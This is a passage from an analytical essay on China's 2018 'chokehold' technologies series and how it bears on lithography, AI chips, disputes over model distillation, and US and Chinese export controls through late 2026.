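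The idea and its vocabulary were also older than the newspaper's series, though the series may have helped to popularise the idea. The 2006 science plan had already put the science ministry in charge of listing key technologies, and a national innovation strategy of 2016 warned of chokepoints under foreign control. According to Schindowski and colleagues, terms such as "technology self-reliance" became more prominent in policy documents from 2020 onward, two years after the series.

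There is less evidence that the series influenced what the government funded. The Academy of Sciences had an internal list that shared only a few items with the newspaper's. Lithography and bearing steel were on both, but aircraft tyres were only on the Academy's. Bai said he drew his research tasks from the American control list.

The timing of the extra chip money suggests that American controls on Huawei prompted it. In June 2018 the United States imposed 25 percent tariffs on Chinese chips while its ban on ZTE was still in force, yet Beijing did not retaliate in kind or begin a new push to separate its chip industry from America's. Fuller dates that push to the months after May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which sales of American technology require a licence. The listing threatened Huawei's access to EDA software. A year later,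 Washington also restricted the use of American equipment to make Huawei's chips. The newspaper had described China's weakness in lithography and EDA software in 2018, but the extra money came only after the Huawei controls.

Fuller's evidence has limits. A fund that large takes time to raise, so some of the planning may have begun before May 2019. He also writes only about chips, and most of the 35 technologies lie outside that industry.

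### A list without lithography

In June 2024 the China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists' societies, published its annual list of major challenges, which did not include lithography. TrendForce's *China Lists Semiconductor Self-Reliance Challenges, Excluding Lithography Equipment* (2024) relayed the explanation that the association left it out to play down the damage done by American sanctions.

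But the list contained 30 challenges from all of science, engineering and industry, including cleaner coal power, dams in earthquake zones and the ancestry of the Chinese people, according to The Star's *China science body lists digital humans and optical chips among key challenges* (2024). One of the few chip entries concerned the quality of large silicon crystals. A committee of 30 academicians chose the entries by anonymous vote, according to CAST (2024). A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware story *Key chipmaking tools are missing from China's new self-made list* had looked through the association's earlier lists and found lithography only in the one for 2020. If that is right, its absence in 2024 was normal. Secrecy may also explain it, since the hidden EUV project was under way at the time.

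### How the idea reached AI

In his May 2018 speech, Xi treated AI as an opportunity, one of the technologies that would reshape the world economy. The chokehold idea spread to AI later, mostly through hardware. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for using the whole-nation system and for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software.

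An AI chip depends on two other products that could each be a chokehold. One is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed data to the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate this market, and the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. The other is the software programmers use to run AI models on a chip. Nvidia's version, CUDA, has been the industry standard for years, so a Chinese company that switches to Huawei's chips may have to rewrite and retest its programs, the same problem that rivals to Android faced.

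Chinese scientists also describe AI models in the language of self-reliance. In January 2026 the aerospace engineer Bao Weimin, a vice-president of CAST, wrote that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had broken a foreign monopoly on large AI models. The newspaper had described microspheres and screen materials in similar terms.

### Lithography in late 2026

China now makes lithography machines far better than those of 2018, but only a few. In July 2026 Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was reported to have begun producing immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print finer patterns by placing a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year,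 according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

The Chinese machines still need testing. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a chip factory needs a machine that can print thousands of silicon discs quickly, accurately and without breaking down, and that a handful of early machines is not enough to show that the Chinese design can do this. According to Stanciuc, the first Chinese-made advanced DUV machine uses lenses from Zeiss, although the German company says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Stanciuc is right, China has begun to replace ASML's machine but still relies on Zeiss for the lenses, which took decades to master. Chinese chipmakers also still buy from ASML, which made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026.

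EUV is further off. Engineers finished the secret prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips by that December, and the government's target for those is 2028. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. The light source produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's commercial machines use about 250 watts or more.

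The start-up promised a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought the publicity might be meant to persuade Washington that its controls were pointless. He recalled the excitement a few years earlier over a Chinese DUV machine, but said he had yet to hear of it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon, another specialist in the field, pointed to a domestic motive, because state-backed projects have to show results to keep attracting money.

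### Chips for AI

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer several times with DUV light, but this takes longer and leaves more room for error. SMIC can produce 7-nanometre-class chips this way, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in late 2025. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design AI chips.

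Chinese AI chips are now clearly in demand. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026, though Chinese chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. A month later, Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). Sales are weak evidence of which chips are better, because American controls and Chinese policy both keep Nvidia from competing freely in China.

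Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 and still trails Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The company is trying to make up for weaker chips by developing its own memory and connecting many processors into one large system. But it also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate from the number of chips and the performance of each that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

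In 2018, Hu Weiwu of the Loongson project forecast that China would have a competitive chip ecosystem by 2025. Judging by these figures, he was right that Chinese chips would find large markets at home, but too optimistic if "competitive" means matching foreign companies in performance and volume. The Chinese Academy of Engineering still counted chips among the chokehold industries in 2026. His other forecast, that China could withstand an embargo like the one on ZTE by 2023, was more accurate. That year Huawei, under much longer-lasting controls than ZTE, released a 5G phone with a Chinese-made processor, although Chinese chip factories still relied on foreign machines.

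### Models and the distillation dispute

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in the chips that run them. The strongest models in late 2026 are American, but the best models with publicly downloadable weights are Chinese and only some months behind.

American officials attribute part of this progress to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the evidence substantial. In September 2026 the US government again accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

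In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-generated text. If the American officials are right, the break in the monopoly that Bao described still depends partly on foreign supply. But losing that supply would do less immediate harm than losing a lithography supplier, because Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained.

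## What the series is used to argue about export controls

In 2022 CSET's study *Chokepoints* brought the newspaper series to English readers. Its appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, separates claims by named experts from claims by the newspaper and puts CSET's own remarks in brackets. The appendix offers almost no independent evidence on whether the claims were true.

CSET drew four findings from the articles:

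- The most acute dependencies were on one or a few companies in the United States and other democracies, above all for high-end electronic parts and special steels.
- Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy and bought foreign parts they trusted.
- Breakthroughs at Chinese universities and institutes often never reached the market.
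- China was replacing some imports through its own research, reverse engineering and the purchase of foreign companies.

Neither this summary nor CSET's one-page *Summary of Chokepoints* recommends for or against export controls. The findings could support either side. The first finding would be useful to an official choosing what to ban, while the second suggests that a ban might help Chinese suppliers.

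Journalists mostly used the study as a guide to China's weaknesses. The Register presented the 35 as the technologies that worried Beijing most, and The Wire China's *What China Needs* called the articles "slightly dated" but "unusually candid". The Asymmetric, a newsletter, includes the list in its account of a national campaign to find and remove chokepoints. This makes the newspaper series look more like state planning than it was. Others have used the list as a measure of China's progress or as a substitute for the official list that Beijing does not publish.

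### The case for controls

The Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that the United States should deny China the technologies it needs for military AI by controlling exports of a few chokepoint products. This would work only if China depends on those products and their makers are in the United States or in countries willing to cooperate. A ban would also have to slow Chinese development more than it spurs it, and worse chips would have to result in worse AI.

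### Whether the dependence was real

The series is good evidence that China relied on these imports in 2018, because many of the people it quoted worked with the products. The head of a chip company in Shaanxi said China imported 90 percent of its equipment for making silicon wafers. A nanotechnology researcher said American polishing machines cost over $1.5 million each on average and orders were backed up to the end of 2019.

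But the newspaper had reasons to stress weakness. It belonged to a ministry that ran research programmes, and its editor was campaigning against boastful journalism. At least eight of the 35 articles included calls for state support. A vice president at a pump manufacturer wanted "policy support" to help replace imports, and a chip engineer asked why a government that subsidised appliances for the countryside could not subsidise computers with Chinese chips.

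Some experts had the opposite interest. The article on databases relied on an employee of IBM, a leading foreign supplier, to explain why companies were reluctant to switch systems. In the article on transmission electron microscopes, a man who provided technical support for Thermo Fisher, the American owner of the microscope maker FEI, said no Chinese company made such microscopes. These claims may well be right, but neither man had much reason to look hard for a Chinese alternative.

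Some of the evidence was also old by 2018. According to the summary that CSET translated, the 90-nanometre figure for Chinese lithography came from an exhibition of achievements under the 2011–2015 five-year plan. CSET's English appendix also mistakenly uses a passage about touch sensors for robots to describe China's difficulties with LiDAR.

The list is much better evidence of what China imported in 2018 than of what an export ban would do today. Cutting off China's supply of LiDAR sensors would now achieve little, and the list leaves out the AI chips and high-bandwidth memory at the centre of current American controls.

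Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* objects more generally that American policymakers adopted the idea of a chokepoint without defining or testing it. It cites two Stanford academics who use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably, although a company can lead a market whose customers could manage without it. The paper also notes that few people outside policy circles believe such chokepoints can last long.

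### Suppliers outside American control

Many of the markets in the series were very concentrated. Only three companies in the world made transmission electron microscopes, and four foreign companies held 70 percent of China's market for high-performance piston pumps. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes the theory that such concentration gives Washington power. The theory's best-known proponents, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, compare the United States to "a spider at the heart of a global web".

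Many of the companies in the series are Japanese or European. The United States can restrict some foreign companies' sales through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule does not cover a German bearing made without that technology.

Export controls therefore need the cooperation of allies. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) revisited her argument from two years earlier that cooperation with other countries was vital to controls on advanced chips. According to the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, the United States imposed its AI chip controls on its own and coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands only later.

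Pressure on allies also has drawbacks. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) quotes transatlantic trade associations complaining that applying American rules abroad gives European companies "incentives to avoid US technology". If enough companies avoid it, the rules will cover fewer products.

### Whether a ban slows China or finds it customers

Supporters of controls point out that China wanted self-reliance anyway. FDD argues that Xi Jinping's drive for it began before the American chip controls and so cannot be a response to them. The goal did come first, but American restrictions have sped up China's pursuit of it. USCC's *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022), from a commission that advises Congress, concluded that American action against Chinese telecoms companies and the allied response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led Beijing to speed up its longstanding plans. The extra state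 money for chip equipment and design software also came only after the controls on Huawei in 2019. Steinfeld (2025) warns that Chinese companies and officials may put such money into technologies that the United States cannot control.

The newspaper's own articles supply a stronger argument against controls. By cutting off imports, a foreign ban gives Chinese suppliers the customers that Beijing could not persuade to buy from them. Appeals to buy Chinese had often failed. People had called for replacing foreign databases twenty years earlier, but the staff who ran the systems were reluctant to change. Toray, the Japanese carbon-fibre maker, had spent nearly 30 years correcting its products to suit Boeing, and few Chinese suppliers had a customer that patient.

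Export controls are most likely to hold China back where it has no working substitute for the foreign product, and most likely to backfire where it has a mediocre one. In 2018 there was no Chinese-made transmission electron microscope on the market, so a ban would have left laboratories with nothing to switch to. Chinese pumps were at least usable, so a ban on foreign pumps would have given their makers a captive market.

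Chinese companies sometimes tried to replace imports before any ban. Beijing Tobor, which builds machines for maintaining railway track, stepped up its research on cutters in 2016 "to ward off possible embargoes or unilateral price increases". When the American company Illumina suddenly raised the price of its gene-sequencing reagents, a Chinese customer (almost certainly BGI, according to CSET) bought another foreign company and eventually built its own sequencer. Export controls are therefore not the only cause of Chinese efforts to replace imports, since a supplier's price increase can also prompt them.

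### An engineer's prediction about design software

The article on EDA software makes a prediction that later events can partly test. Xia Gang, chief engineer of the China Information Security Research Institute, told the newspaper that a short ban would be "very worrying". He expected Chinese users to find pirated copies of the foreign programs and wait for the ban to end, so domestic companies would gain no customers. An embargo lasting decades, he said, would force China to "stand on its own feet". Xia also wanted the state to treat EDA as a strategic industry, so he had an interest in arguing that the market would not solve the problem.

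Huawei, under American controls since 2019, is the closest case to the long embargo. In 2023 it released a phone with a Chinese-made processor, though Laha notes that experts disagree about how much of a domestic breakthrough this was. Huawei still moved to domestic suppliers much faster than Xia's "decades" implied. But it also had heavy state backing, so the embargo alone may not explain the speed.

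Nvidia responded to the October 2022 chip rules by selling China slightly slower chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a think-tank report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). BIS tightened the rules a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. They could rent time on chips abroad that they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Other chips entered China despite the ban. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these restricted Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (more than a typical nuclear reactor generates), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

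Buyers could not pirate chips, but they rented or smuggled them instead. Although the chip controls had lasted for years, many buyers behaved as Xia had expected them to in a short ban. The length of a ban may therefore matter less than whether buyers can still get the foreign product some other way. Huawei had fewer ways to get foreign chips than most Chinese companies, and it switched away from them sooner.

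The restriction on EDA software was too brief to test the prediction. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of the software to China, and China Daily reported that the administration had told American and European suppliers not to sell there without a licence. The restriction lasted little more than a month, according to The Wire China's *The Chip Catalyst* (2025), so a Chinese chip designer who waited would have lost very little.

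But Chinese users were already moving away from foreign EDA software. The three leading firms' share of the Chinese market fell from around 90 percent to nearly 70 percent in about six years, according to another report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The report argues that export controls accelerated the shift away from American technology. Xia's prediction did not account for buyers who may start switching because they fear the next ban, even while they can still buy the foreign product.

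Kleinhans (2022) argued that the United States and its allies could use EDA software to curb Chinese chip design in the medium term. TrendForce expects American restrictions to speed up the development of Chinese EDA software for older kinds of chips, because Chinese factories make many of them and can work closely with the programmers. Those factories have less experience with the newest chips to share, so a full ban could slow Chinese designers of those chips.

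### Whether worse chips mean worse AI

The series provides no evidence on whether export controls can weaken Chinese military AI. The Hinrich Foundation argues that they can, because Chinese military AI systems use American chips. China also produces few AI chips of its own.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an expert comment republished by Wired-Gov, argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and partly because they rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. The best Chinese models are indeed only some months behind the best American ones.

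That small gap does not show that chips are unimportant. Chinese companies trained their models while they could still buy slower Nvidia chips, rent better ones abroad and obtain others illegally. They may also have learned from the outputs of American models. The controls have never cut Chinese companies off completely, so the results so far cannot show how far Chinese AI would fall behind under a complete cutoff.

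### American rules in late 2026

American policy loosened in early 2026 and tightened again in November. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list any remote users in China. Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

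Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in one quarter, then stopped shipping them to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November but did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the United States.

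Two days later, a new rule targeted the rental of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that exporters anywhere now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The threshold applies to the total for a data centre or for several linked centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. The rule does not cover smaller rentals.

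Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in Chinese hands. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that within weeks, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. The firm thinks Chinese labs may now train their models at home and run them abroad. If so, they will need more chips inside China, and Huawei will gain customers.

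### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China researchers, describes how Beijing gradually built its system in response to American controls, mainly to deter and coerce other countries. China's early rules, from the late 1990s, followed international efforts to stop the spread of weapons. The Export Control Law of 2020 shifted the focus towards economic conflict.

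One of China's main export control tools is a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. The July 2025 version, which CSET translated, added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. In 2018, the newspaper had listed the separator, a battery component, among China's chokeholds.

A more ambitious proposal, a sanctions list covering 63 technology sectors, drew attention in June 2026. The Star's report on it, *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), observed that China was no longer merely a target of restrictions. The list came from a research paper that scholars at four state-affiliated institutes published that March. The newsletter Sinica stresses that it is not government policy, though, like the 2018 series, it is easy to mistake for an official plan.

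The government issued its own draft on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and also covers design methods for some advanced AI chips. It would apply when companies deploy models containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use a model through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

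Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts told *Global Times* that China used to rely on foreign technology but now both imports and exports technology.

The same tests apply to China's export controls as to America's. Battery and solar technology give Beijing leverage because China leads in both. Its AI models give it much less because foreign customers can buy stronger American ones. If Beijing withheld something foreign companies needed, they would have the same reason to build their own as China had after the ban on ZTE.
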